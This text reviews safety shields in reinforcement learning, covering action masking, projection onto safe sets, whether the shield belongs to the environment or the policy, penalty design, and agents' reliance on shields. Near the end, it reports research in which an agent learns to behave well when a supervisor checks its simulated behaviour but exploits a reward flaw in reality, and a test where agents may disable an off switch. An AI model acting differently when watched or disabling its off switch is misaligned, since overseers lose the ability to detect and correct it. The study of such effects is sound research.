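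Sometimes the program can do most of the checking in advance. Zhang and colleagues had 87 reactions that need a second ingredient and about 118,000 possible ingredients. Whether an ingredient suits a reaction does not depend on the current molecule, so one processor could compute all the masks in about ten minutes, and later training runs could reuse them. The masks left a median of about 1,000 ingredients per reaction, and there were no recorded invalid reactions in nine training runs of about a million steps each. Safety usually depends on the current state, which makes it harder to check actions in advance.

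Among the continuous methods, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long to train on the walker task as ordinary PPO, and the ray mask took 2.7 times as long. Random replacement took 2.5 times as long, so masking was not always slower than replacement. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so Stolz and colleagues did not test it on that task.

Masked actions also receive no learning signal of their own. In case 1, correct masking raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, while C's stays the same. By the time the masked policy chooses A 99 per cent of the time, the original policy still gives C a probability of about 17 per cent. Learning has almost stopped by then, because the masked policy has little left to improve. In a neural network, C's logit would change too, but only through changes to shared parameters.

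The μRTS agents showed the same weakness when Huang and Ontañón removed the mask. On the largest map, they selected an invalid unit about 150 times per game. They still earned 17.4 points, far more than the agents trained with penalties, because enough of their remaining actions were useful. Invalid actions only waste time in that game, but if they caused crashes, an agent trained this way could not operate without its mask.

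## Should the shield count as part of the environment or of the policy?

Whether the shield counts as part of the environment or of the policy makes no difference for PPO and similar algorithms, which combine a stochastic policy with a critic that evaluates states, because both views lead to the same updates. The choice matters for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3, which improve the policy by following the gradient of a critic with respect to actions. Treating the shield as part of the environment takes much less computation for these algorithms. It was also more reliable in one careful comparison, although an earlier benchmark gave mixed results.

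### The case for each view

If the shield belongs to the environment, everything after the proposed action is a black box to the learner. The algorithm's code stays the same, and Hunt and colleagues argue that its guarantees still hold. The shield can be a lookup table, a random draw or a numerical solver, and it need not be differentiable. It runs only once per environment step and never during learning updates.

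The drawback of treating the shield as part of the environment is that the learner has to discover the shield's behaviour from experience. If the shield limits steering to 10 degrees, a critic that takes actions as input must learn from data that 12, 14 and 20 degrees all have the same effect, even though the designer already knows this.

If the shield counts as part of the policy, the projection becomes the policy's last layer, so every output is safe. The learner differentiates through this layer to compute how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. The critic has to evaluate only the safe actions that the environment receives. This approach suits projection because the executed action usually varies smoothly with the proposed one. It helps little with a failsafe controller that always brakes equally hard, because the derivative is then zero.

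Markgraf and colleagues compared the two views for projection onto a convex safe set, where every proposal has exactly one nearest safe action.

### Where the two views agree

The network proposes an action, the projection makes it safe, and the environment responds. These steps are the same whether the shield counts as part of the environment or of the policy, so the return is the same function of the network parameters $\theta$ in both cases.

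Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the best achievable values are equal. Their proof, much like Hunt and colleagues', relies on the fact that an agent can reproduce any safe policy by proposing its actions directly. The theorem covers only the best possible policies, which learners rarely find in continuous problems.

Their Lemma 1 is the earlier result for A2C. It shows that treating the shield as part of the environment or as part of the policy gives identical updates if the policy is stochastic, the critic evaluates states, and the update uses the score of the proposed action. Two learners, one for each view, that start from the same parameters and data therefore stay identical throughout training.

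In experiments, A2C's average return was identical to two decimal places whether the program treated the shield as part of the environment or of the policy. It was −177.09 on a pendulum task, −66.09 on a quadrotor, −19.46 in navigation and −14.14 in energy management. The updates can be the same under both views and still be poor, as on the pendulum, where TD3 reached about −11.

If a program that takes the policy view used the executed policy's score instead, the two views would agree only on average. The lemma also does not cover algorithms such as SAC, whose policy is stochastic but whose critic takes actions as input.

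### OptLayer and what it tested

Markgraf and colleagues cite *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) as an example of the policy view. OptLayer finds the nearest action that satisfies linear constraints. It always runs ten iterations of a standard solver, each made of differentiable operations, so gradients could pass through the whole layer.

In their experiments, Pham and colleagues trained a stochastic policy with TRPO and left end-to-end training for later. They compared different choices of which action to record. A simulated six-joint industrial arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, subject to 36 joint limits and 20 collision constraints.

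| Training method | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Shield, proposed action | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Shield, executed action | not reached in 7,000 | – |
| Shield, both actions, penalty on proposals | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

No shielded run had a collision. Training with the proposed action recorded took slightly fewer episodes than training without a shield but more time, partly because collisions ended the unshielded episodes early.

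The failure with executed actions fits the bias derived earlier. Pham and colleagues suggest that the corrected actions were at first too far from the proposed actions to represent the policy TRPO was optimising.

Pham and colleagues' success with using both the proposed and executed actions is harder to explain, because the same kind of record hurt PPO in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. Pham and colleagues made two separate updates, first on the penalised proposals and then on the executed actions. They did not test the penalty alone, so the gain may have come from the penalty rather than the extra update.

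### The gradient through a projection

A deterministic policy outputs a single action, $\mu_\theta(s)$, and so has no log-probability to differentiate. Instead, the learner trains a critic $Q(s,a)$ and moves the policy's output in the direction in which the critic's value rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\big].$$

In the environment view, this formula applies as it stands. The critic learns the value of each proposal, including the effect of the shield.

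In the policy view, the critic learns $Q_K(s,b)$, the value of executing $b$. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the projection, so that $b = \Phi(s, \mu_\theta(s))$. By the chain rule, the gradient gains a factor for how the executed action responds to the proposal:

$$\nabla_\theta J_K = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_b Q_K(s,b)\big].$$

The matrix $M$ is the correction matrix in Proposition 1 of Gros and colleagues. It is the identity when the proposed action is safe, and otherwise we can derive it from the conditions that define the nearest safe action.

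Suppose the safe set is $h(b) \le 0$ and the proposal $a$ lies outside it. The nearest safe action then lies on the boundary, and the line from it to the proposal is perpendicular to the boundary:

$$b - a + \lambda \nabla h(b) = 0, \qquad h(b) = 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number. If we now move the proposal by a small amount $da$, the executed action moves by $db$, and both equations must still hold:

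$$H\, db + \nabla h(b)\, d\lambda = da, \qquad \nabla h(b)^\top db = 0, \qquad H = I + \lambda \nabla^2 h(b).$$

The middle equation means that the executed action can move only along the boundary. Let the columns of $N$ be perpendicular unit vectors along the boundary, and write $db = N n$. Multiplying the first equation by $N^\top$ removes the term with $d\lambda$ and leaves $N^\top H N\, n = N^\top da$. Therefore

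$$db = M\, da, \qquad M = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top.$$

If several limits apply at once, $N$ contains only the directions that run along all of them.

On a flat boundary, $H$ is the identity and $M$ removes the part of a movement perpendicular to the boundary. A curved boundary also rescales the part parallel to it. If the safe set is a disc of radius $R$ and the proposal lies at distance $d$ from its centre, moving the proposal sideways moves the executed action $R/d$ times as far. At a corner in two dimensions, $M$ is zero because no direction runs along both edges.

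The derivation requires that the active limits be independent of one another and that the nearest point be well defined. The derivative does not exist when a proposal lies exactly on the boundary, where the projection switches on, but Gros and colleagues show that this has probability zero.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an agent chooses two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the safe set is the rectangle with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $y$ between −3 and 3. There is one step, and its reward is

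$$r = -(x - 0.5)^2 - y^2,$$

so the best action is (0.5, 0), well inside the safe set. The policy currently proposes (3, 2). The shield executes (1, 2), which earns −4.25.

At the executed action, the reward's gradient is (−1, −4), so lowering either coordinate would increase the reward. In the policy view, $M$ removes the first component because it is perpendicular to the edge at $x = 1$, which leaves a gradient of (0, −4). In the environment view, a perfect critic assigns the value $-0.25 - y^2$ to every proposal with $x$ above 1. This value does not depend on $x$, so its gradient is also (0, −4).

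Both learners lower $y$ to zero and then stop at the proposal (3, 0), which the shield turns into (1, 0). They receive a reward of −0.25, although 0 was achievable. The gradient is correct throughout, because a small change in $x$ does not change the action the agent executes.

With $y$ at 0, every proposal with $x$ above 1 becomes (1, 0), which is an example of action aliasing. The problem is worse at corners, where any proposal with $x$ above 1 and $y$ above 3 becomes (1, 3), which earns −9.25, and the gradient for these proposals is zero in both directions.

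Where this information is lost depends on the view. In the policy view, the zero comes from $M$, so it is exact no matter how well the critic has learned. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) call this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. In the environment view, the zero comes from the critic's shape, an effect Markgraf and colleagues call flat-lining. A neural network learns that shape only approximately, and its errors can be useful.

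For example, suppose a crude critic fits a straight line to the rewards for $x$ between 0.5 and 3, with $y$ held fixed. The best fit has a slope of −0.068, although the true slope beyond $x = 1$ is zero. This small error pulls the proposal back towards the safe set, but a different error could push it further out.

Markgraf and colleagues showed both effects in a small test. They fixed one state of a quadrotor task, trained a critic on random actions, and then updated a single proposed action 50 times. Without a shield, the action reached the safe optimum. In the environment view, it stayed outside the safe set, and in the policy view, it made no progress perpendicular to the boundary. In a similar test on a navigation task, the action got stuck at a corner in the policy view.

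The problem is less severe for a stochastic policy if some of its proposals are safe. If a Gaussian policy for $x$ has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16 per cent of its proposals fall below 1. The slope of its expected reward with respect to the mean is −0.075, so gradient ascent moves the mean towards the safe region. With a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation, only about one proposal in 30,000 falls below 1, and the slope is practically zero.

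### Two ways to get the gradient wrong

A program can also mix parts of the two views. The table shows the result for the proposal (3, 2).

| Critic learns from | Slope taken at | Correction matrix | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions | proposed action | not needed | (0, −4) |
| Executed actions | executed action | yes | (0, −4) |
| Executed actions | executed action | no | (−1, −4) |
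| Executed actions | proposed action | no | arbitrary |

Omitting the matrix biases the gradient, as Gros and colleagues point out, and whether it helps depends on where the best action lies. It seems to help here, because the gradient (−1, −4) would bring the proposal back inside. If the reward were highest at the unsafe action (4, 0), the uncorrected gradient would be (6, −4) and would push $x$ further and further out.

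That is harmless as long as the policy can change $x$ and $y$ independently, since the shield discards the change in $x$. In a network, one parameter may affect both. Suppose increasing a parameter raises $x$ and $y$ by the same amount. The uncorrected derivative is $6 - 4 = 2$, so the learner increases the parameter. Only the change in $y$ reaches the environment, so the correct derivative is $-4$ and the increase lowers the return.

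The combination in the last row is worse. The critic is trained only on actions inside the safe set, but the policy update uses the critic's gradient at actions outside it. Several earlier papers used this combination as their baseline, which made other methods look better than they otherwise would have.

### TD3 with the shield on either side

Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 on four tasks. Two were balancing a pendulum and balancing a quadrotor. In the navigation task, a point had to reach a goal past three obstacles. In the energy task, the agent controlled a building's battery and heat pump to keep the indoor temperature near a target at low cost. They trained each method seven times and evaluated each run on ten random seeds. The table shows average returns without any penalty for overrides, and training time relative to the environment view.

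| Task | Return, shield in environment | Return, shield in policy | Relative time, shield in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | 3.6 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | 12.3 |

The policy view did slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three tasks. Several of its runs failed to converge, which lowered its averages and made its results more variable. On the energy task, for example, the standard deviation of the return was 19.3 with the shield in the policy and 8.8 with it in the environment.

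Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difference to the exact zeros in $M$, which affect every update, whereas a flat critic hinders learning only to the extent that it is accurate. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly by varying the critic's accuracy. If it is right, part of the environment view's advantage comes from the critic's errors, and a more accurate critic could reduce that advantage.

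The extra time comes from solving the projection and differentiating the solution for the actions in each training batch. How much time this takes depends on the safety check. For navigation, the solver only had to ensure that a single action lay inside a known set. For the other tasks, it had to ensure that every state the system might reach next, under any disturbance, stayed within a safe region.

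The policy view, with an added term that discourages unsafe proposals, matched or beat a penalised environment view on every task, but it took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long as the plain environment view. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster solvers to narrow this gap.

### Frank-Wolfe policy optimisation

Another option is to keep the projection but never differentiate through it. Lin and colleagues do this with the Frank-Wolfe method, which optimises a function over a convex set. For each state in a batch, the learner projects the proposed action onto the safe set and computes the critic's gradient with respect to the action at that projected point. It then finds the safe action $c$ that lies furthest in the direction of the gradient and takes a small step from the projected action towards $c$. The network learns to output the resulting reference action by ordinary regression.

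In the two-dimensional example, the projected action is (1, 2) and the slope is (−1, −4). The safe action furthest in that direction is the corner (−1, −3). A 5 per cent step towards it gives the reference action (0.9, 1.75). Regression then pulls the proposal from (3, 2) towards that point, so $x$ falls as well as $y$.

The projection moves $x$ from 3 to 1, and the reward moves it only another 0.1. The method therefore pulls $x$ towards the safe set, much as a penalty on the distance between the proposed and executed actions would.

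Lin and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and an exact critic, a version without a neural network never makes the policy worse and converges to a point where no small safe change improves it. There is no such proof for the version with a network.

Their experiments used DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, with five random seeds. On a bike-sharing task with five stations, the gradient was mostly close to zero at the input of an OptLayer but never zero at its output, which is direct evidence that the projection was blocking it. On a simulated running robot with a limit on its total power, the Frank-Wolfe method scored 6,513, compared with 1,399 for DDPG with an OptLayer and 2,747 for DDPG with plain projection. Only 3 per cent of the actions the Frank-Wolfe method proposed were unsafe.

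PPO earned 1,459 and SAC earned 4,874 on the same task with projection. These figures are weak evidence about the two views of the shield, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. The plain DDPG baseline also used the faulty combination described above, in which the critic learned from executed actions but the policy mostly followed the critic's slope at unsafe proposals.

### A wider benchmark

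*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) included the environment view as a baseline. It compared 13 algorithms on four simulated robots under twelve action constraints, with ten random seeds for each combination.

They also tested two alternatives to projecting onto the nearest safe action. Alpha-projection moves an unsafe proposal straight towards a central point of the safe set until it reaches the boundary. Radial squashing instead shrinks the whole action space into the safe set. If $c$ is the centre and $e$ is the boundary point in the direction of the proposal $a$, the executed action is

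$$c + \tanh\!\left(\frac{\|a-c\|}{\|e-c\|}\right)(e - c).$$

Alpha-projection spreads proposals that lie beyond a corner over the nearby edges, so they no longer all lead to the same action. But it still maps all unsafe proposals on the same ray from the centre to one point. In the example, with the centre at (0, 0), it maps (3, 2) to (1, 0.67). The gradient with respect to the proposal is then (0.30, −0.44), which is perpendicular to the ray. A step in this direction improves the executed action but does not bring the proposal closer to the safe set.

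Radial squashing sends different proposals to different actions, so its gradient never reaches zero, but it can become very small. For a proposal three times as far from the centre as the boundary, the slope along the ray is about 1 per cent of its value at the centre.

The table shows average returns for TD3 on the four tasks where every method could run. "Mismatched" is the faulty combination, in which the critic learns from executed actions but the policy follows the critic's gradient at the proposed action. None of these versions has an explicit penalty.

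| Robot | Mismatched | Environment | Policy | Frank-Wolfe | Alpha-projection | Radial squashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | −4.7 | 17.8 | 19.1 | 19.7 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,108 | 5,826 | 7,053 | 5,984 | 7,245 | 7,387 |
| Hopper | 3,166 | 3,193 | 3,154 | 3,041 | 3,262 | 3,221 |
| Walker | 2,138 | 3,409 | 2,837 | 3,644 | 3,483 | 4,013 |

Here the environment view was not generally better than the policy view. It scored lower on the arm and on HalfCheetah, by nearly three standard errors each time. The two were about equal on Hopper, and on Walker the environment view scored higher, but the difference was well within the noise. On four other constraints for the arm, neither view was clearly better.

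The results may differ from those of Markgraf and colleagues partly because Kasaura and colleagues squashed each network output into a fixed range before projecting. This limited how far proposals could drift from the safe set, which made it easier for exploration noise to bring them back.

The comparison used batches of only 16 samples for the three robots other than the arm, because the differentiable layer was too slow at the usual batch sizes. The solver could not handle some of the other constraints. With the usual batch size, training with the shield as part of the environment scored 8,255 on HalfCheetah, more than any method in the table did with small batches. A slow method can therefore do worse in practice even if it performs well at equal batch sizes.

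The HalfCheetah constraint was the same one Lin and colleagues had used. At the usual batch size, the Frank-Wolfe method scored 6,213, about the same as the mismatched baseline (6,062) and well below the environment view. Its large lead in the original experiment may have depended on the choice of baseline and on the older DDPG algorithm. On the two-joint arm, it still beat the mismatched baseline and had the highest score in the table.

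The environment view also let Kasaura and colleagues use SAC unchanged. SAC needs the log-density of its actions to reward exploration, and a projected policy has no ordinary density, so they did not combine it with a differentiable projection layer. In the environment view, SAC can use the density of the proposed action, and it ranked among the top three methods on most constraints. They recommend it as a first choice because it is also fast and easy to implement.

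For alpha-projection with SAC, Kasaura and colleagues derived a separate density for actions on the boundary. This takes more work, and adding the two densities' entropies requires an arbitrary choice of how much the boundary counts. Radial squashing has an ordinary density, but with SAC it failed on one of the arm's constraints, scoring −2.3, while SAC with the shield treated as part of the environment scored 18.2. They could not explain this result.

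### When the simulator is differentiable

Some learners can differentiate their simulator's equations. They compute how a small change in an action would alter later states and rewards, and pass this gradient directly back to the policy. According to *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, such methods often outperform learning from samples and need fewer interactions with the environment.

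For these learners, the gradient has to pass through the shield to reach the policy, so the shield cannot be a black box even if we count it as part of the environment. The correction matrix therefore appears in both views. In the two-dimensional example, the simulator would supply the exact gradient (0, −4), so there would be no critic error to move $x$ back towards the safe set.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients* therefore modifies both the mapping from unsafe to safe actions and the gradient the learner uses for that mapping. The paper presents the resulting safeguard, tested on three control tasks, as the first effective one for this kind of learning.

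## Why does the agent keep proposing unsafe actions, and do penalties stop it?

An agent keeps proposing an unsafe action if the shield's replacement yields a higher return than the agent's average. The gradient then makes the unsafe proposal more likely. This is the correct gradient of the shielded return, but the trained policy comes to rely on the shield. Penalising each override usually makes unsafe proposals rarer, but a penalty weight that helps on one task can ruin performance on another, and penalised agents may still break the safety rules once the shield is removed.

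### How a correct gradient leads to reliance

In case 2, A earns 0, B earns 1, and the shield replaces C with B, so proposing C also earns 1. The correct gradient for the logits of A, B and C is (−0.21, 0.06, 0.15). C's logit rises faster than B's because a softmax policy's gradient is larger for whichever of two equally good actions the agent already proposes more often.

The effect builds up over training. If the learner follows the exact gradient in small steps, with a separate logit for each action, the probabilities of A, B and C move from (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) to (0.01, 0.09, 0.90). The shielded return is then 0.99, close to the maximum, and the shield overrides 90 per cent of actions. If C would earn −10 when executed, the trained policy would earn −8.91 without the shield, compared with −4.8 for the untrained policy.

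Overrides become more or less frequent depending on how good the replacement is. In case 1, the replacement earns less reward than the agent's average, so C's logit falls even without a penalty. A failsafe controller that brakes hard will often have this effect. Projection can make overrides more frequent, because if the best safe action lies on the limit, overshooting it doesn't reduce the reward. Suppose a Gaussian policy gets more reward the closer it steers to the limit, and the shield clips anything beyond. Raising the mean then increases the reward whenever a proposal falls short of the limit and never reduces it, so the mean keeps drifting outwards, though ever more slowly.

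Shield interventions decline during training in some experiments but remain frequent in others. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a shield for a drifting car made large corrections early in training and fewer later. When Markgraf and colleagues trained A2C on a quadrotor with projection and no penalty, the final policies triggered about 200 overrides per episode, apparently one at every step.

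An agent's reliance on its shield need not matter if the shield stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can reach the best policy that satisfies the constraints while the shield alone ensures safety. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same shield in training and deployment so that robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. But frequent overrides can degrade control. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe chattering, where a controller repeatedly tries to cross a constraint boundary, the shield stops it each time, and the system oscillates.

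### What a penalty does to the gradient

Suppose the designer subtracts $p$ from the reward at each override. In case 2, proposing C now earns $1-p$, and the policy's average return is $0.7-0.5p$. The gradient for C's logit is C's probability times its advantage:

$$0.5\,\big[(1-p) - (0.7-0.5p)\big] = 0.5\,(0.3-0.5p).$$

This is positive for penalties below 0.6 and negative above. The threshold equals A's share of the safe proposals, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), so it falls as the agent learns to avoid A. Once the policy reaches (0.01, 0.09, 0.90), a penalty just over 0.1 is enough to lower C's logit. Any positive penalty makes B strictly better than C at the optimum, since B earns 1 and C earns $1-p$. With a small penalty, though, the agent may first learn to propose C often and then take a long time to stop.

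In principle, a penalty of any size does not reduce the maximum reward the agent can earn, because the agent can avoid overrides by proposing the best safe actions itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make a similar argument, but add that in practice the penalty weight affects the final policy and that the policy is not guaranteed to propose only safe actions.

Penalties can make an agent too cautious in two ways, the first of which arises during learning. In case 2, a penalty above 1.4 makes the average return negative. A earns nothing, which is better than that average, so the gradient raises A's logit as well as B's. With exact gradients the rise in A's logit is temporary, but an agent that stops exploring too early may settle on A.

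A policy with random variation also can't aim exactly at a limit without sometimes crossing it. Suppose the reward rises by 1 for each standard deviation that the executed action moves towards the limit, and the penalty is a weight times the squared size of the correction. The table shows the best mean for a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread.

| Penalty weight | Best mean, in standard deviations | Override rate | Reward lost per step |
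|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 beyond the limit | 81% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.23 inside the limit | 41% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.3 inside the limit | 10% | 1.35 |

The last column compares the policy with one that always acts exactly at the limit. A policy that can also reduce its spread loses less, but then it explores less.

### Constant and distance-based penalties

A constant penalty is the same for every override, so it discourages small violations as much as large ones. It also works with discrete actions. But when nearly every proposal is unsafe, it doesn't indicate which way the policy should change. In the earlier example of a car whose mean steering angle is 14 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a limit of 10, every proposal receives the same penalty, so the gradient is practically zero.

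With a penalty of $w$ times the squared correction, the gradient does pull the mean back towards the limit. In the same example, each extra degree of steering raises the expected penalty by about $8w$. Close to the limit, however, a correction of 0.1 degrees adds a penalty of only $0.01w$, so the agent may keep proposing slightly unsafe actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared correction.

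Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine two terms. Let $m(a)$ be the proposal's safety margin, which is negative when the proposal breaks the constraint. They add to the reward a multiple of

$$\min\big(m(a),\,0\big) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{c^2}\right) - 1,$$

where $a$ is the proposed action, $b$ is the executed action and $c$ sets the scale. The exponential part can never subtract more than 1, but it flattens out for large corrections and so gives little direction there. The first part keeps growing with the size of the violation, which preserves the gradient.

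### Three remedies compared

Penalties improved training on average in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues. Markgraf and colleagues tested them in more detail, with projection shields on four tasks and weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. They compared three remedies, all based on the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions:

- The reward penalty subtracts the weighted distance from the reward, with the shield treated as part of the environment.
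- The per-sample loss adds the weighted distance directly to the policy's loss, so it doesn't depend on a critic. It takes no account of overrides on later steps.
- The penalty critic is a second critic that learns the discounted sum of future penalties for each proposed action. The policy then follows the task critic's gradient through the projection and moves against the penalty critic's gradient.

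The last two are for learners that treat the shield as part of the policy. The table shows average returns for TD3, with the best weight for each remedy in brackets.

| Task | Environment view | With reward penalty | Policy view | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 (0.1) | −10.5 | −8.1 (0.1) | −7.5 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 (2) | −66.3 | −49.3 (2) | −44.3 (2) |
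| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 (0.5) | −51.3 | −26.1 (0.5) | −31.0 (0.5) |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 (0.1) | −26.5 | −13.6 (1) | −12.6 (2) |

Choosing the best of four weights makes every remedy look more effective than it is, and the returns varied widely between runs. Even so, both remedies for the policy view helped on all four tasks, while the reward penalty gave a clear improvement only on the quadrotor.

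On the energy task, the reward penalty reduced overrides from 17.2 per episode to 3.1 or fewer, but the return dropped at every penalty weight, to as low as −23.1. On the pendulum, TD3 almost never triggered the shield even without a penalty, so there were few overrides to prevent, and a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difference between the per-sample loss and the penalty critic to where the best action lies. The per-sample loss is zero for safe proposals, so it can pull an action only as far as the edge of the safe set. This is enough for navigation, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. In the balancing tasks, the best action is often well inside the safe set, and the penalty critic can push proposals past the edge towards it.

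In a one-step problem, a perfect penalty critic would have the same gradient as the per-sample loss, so the critic's extra push must come from penalties on later steps or from the network's smoothing.

### Where penalties hurt A2C

For A2C, the reward penalty and the penalty critic are equivalent in theory because A2C's critic evaluates only states. The table shows average returns under the reward penalty, with the number of overrides in brackets.

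| Weight | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −177.1 (170) | −66.1 (200) | −19.5 (57) | −14.1 (17) |
| 0.1 | −32.9 (1) | −50.5 (162) | −22.0 (66) | −14.1 (13) |
| 0.5 | −24.6 (0) | −52.8 (98) | −41.3 (97) | −13.9 (7) |
| 1 | −114.2 (51) | −50.3 (64) | −50.2 (100) | −13.7 (5) |
| 2 | −156.4 (39) | −51.5 (80) | −56.1 (100) | −13.4 (2) |

On the pendulum, the agent failed without a penalty and succeeded with a moderate reward penalty, but a penalty weight of 2 removed most of the gain. The per-sample loss on the policy mean was far less sensitive to its weight, with returns between −7.1 and −8.0 for every value tested. On the quadrotor, the per-sample loss did worse than the reward penalty, and the shield still intervened at nearly every step.

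Penalties failed most clearly in navigation, where larger ones led to more overrides and lower returns. Markgraf and colleagues point out that safety is difficult to balance against the task and that A2C already did well without a penalty. That may explain the lower returns but not the extra overrides. The penalised agents may have got stuck beside obstacles and kept proposing actions that the shield replaced. Logging where the overrides occurred would show whether this happened.

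### A drone trained with its shield

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also varied the penalty weight in their figure-of-eight experiments with PPO. The table gives the simulated returns, excluding penalties, out of a possible 250. The last column shows how abruptly the controls changed with the shield on.

| Training | Return with shield | Return without shield | Rate of change of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
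| No shield | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No shield, 0.1 penalty per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Shield, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Shield, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Shield, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Shield, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

With the shield on, penalty weights from 0.1 to 10 gave nearly the same return, so the return alone would not have shown how much the agents relied on the shield. When the shield was removed, the agents with the two smallest weights could hardly fly the course. The agent with a weight of 10 kept its average return, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, which suggests that some flights still went badly. A weight of 100 lowered the return slightly but gave the smoothest controls. Adding a shield to agents trained without one lowered their return.

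Each controller then flew a real Crazyflie drone five times, with the shield on, through two figures of eight in 15 seconds. The maximum return was 375. Agents trained with the shield scored 314, 316 and 306 at weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, while an agent trained without a shield or penalty scored 264. An agent trained without a shield but with a penalty of 1 for each constraint violation scored 312, so an ordinary safety penalty gave most of the improvement. The shield's benefit was clearer during training, when violations fell from 14.3 per cent of steps with that penalty to 2.7 per cent with the shield and a weight of 10.

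### Which algorithms adapt to overrides

Reliance on the shield also depends on what the learning algorithm optimises. Langlois and Everitt study this with the modified-action Markov decision process, which adds one function to the usual model:

$$P_A(b \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that action $b$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. For an ordinary shield this is the executed policy $\pi_K(b \mid s)$. The function can also depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who examines how the agent would behave elsewhere.

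They compare four objectives. These are equivalent without overrides but can lead to different policies with them.

| Objective | Example | Accounts for overrides of the current action | Accounts for later overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |

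Evolution strategies test variations of a policy and keep those that get more reward, so they respond to anything that affects the reward. Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa learn action values from executed actions and differ in how they value the next state. Q-learning assumes the best next action will be executed. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action the environment actually received.

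Langlois and Everitt prove that Virtual Sarsa, like Q-learning, converges to the best policy for the environment without overrides if every action keeps being executed, which a strict shield prevents. Virtual Sarsa's policy must also become greedy over time. Empirical Sarsa converges if a consistent solution exists, but one may not. Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, so being on-policy doesn't by itself determine how an algorithm responds to overrides.

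They did not test PPO. When the proposed action is the one recorded, PPO estimates the gradient of the shielded return, so it is closest to reward maximisation.

In the main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation or in reality, and the environment reverses the choice 10 per cent of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks how its policy would act in the simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

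For each algorithm, all 100 runs produced the same policy. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor kept stopping them and their average reward was about −2.6. Empirical Sarsa accounted for being stopped in reality, so it chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, earning about 0.6. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, and earned the most, about 2.7. Honest behaviour would have earned 1.8. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

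An agent may also keep proposing blocked actions because its algorithm values them as if they would be executed. The first two algorithms do this, so overrides don't teach the agent to stop proposing those actions.

Two smaller tests show that ignoring overrides is not always desirable. In one, the agent could disable an off switch that might interrupt it. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite.

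Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can get both right by choosing which action the algorithm observes. If Q-learning is given the action from before the modification, it treats the modification as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This requires the modification to depend only on the policy's choice in the current state.

### What happens when the shield is removed

An agent trained with a shield but no penalty can do worse once the shield is removed than an agent that never had a shield. Yang and colleagues trained PPO to steer a point around obstacles to a goal, and tested each policy in 1,000 random environments.

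| Training | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield or penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

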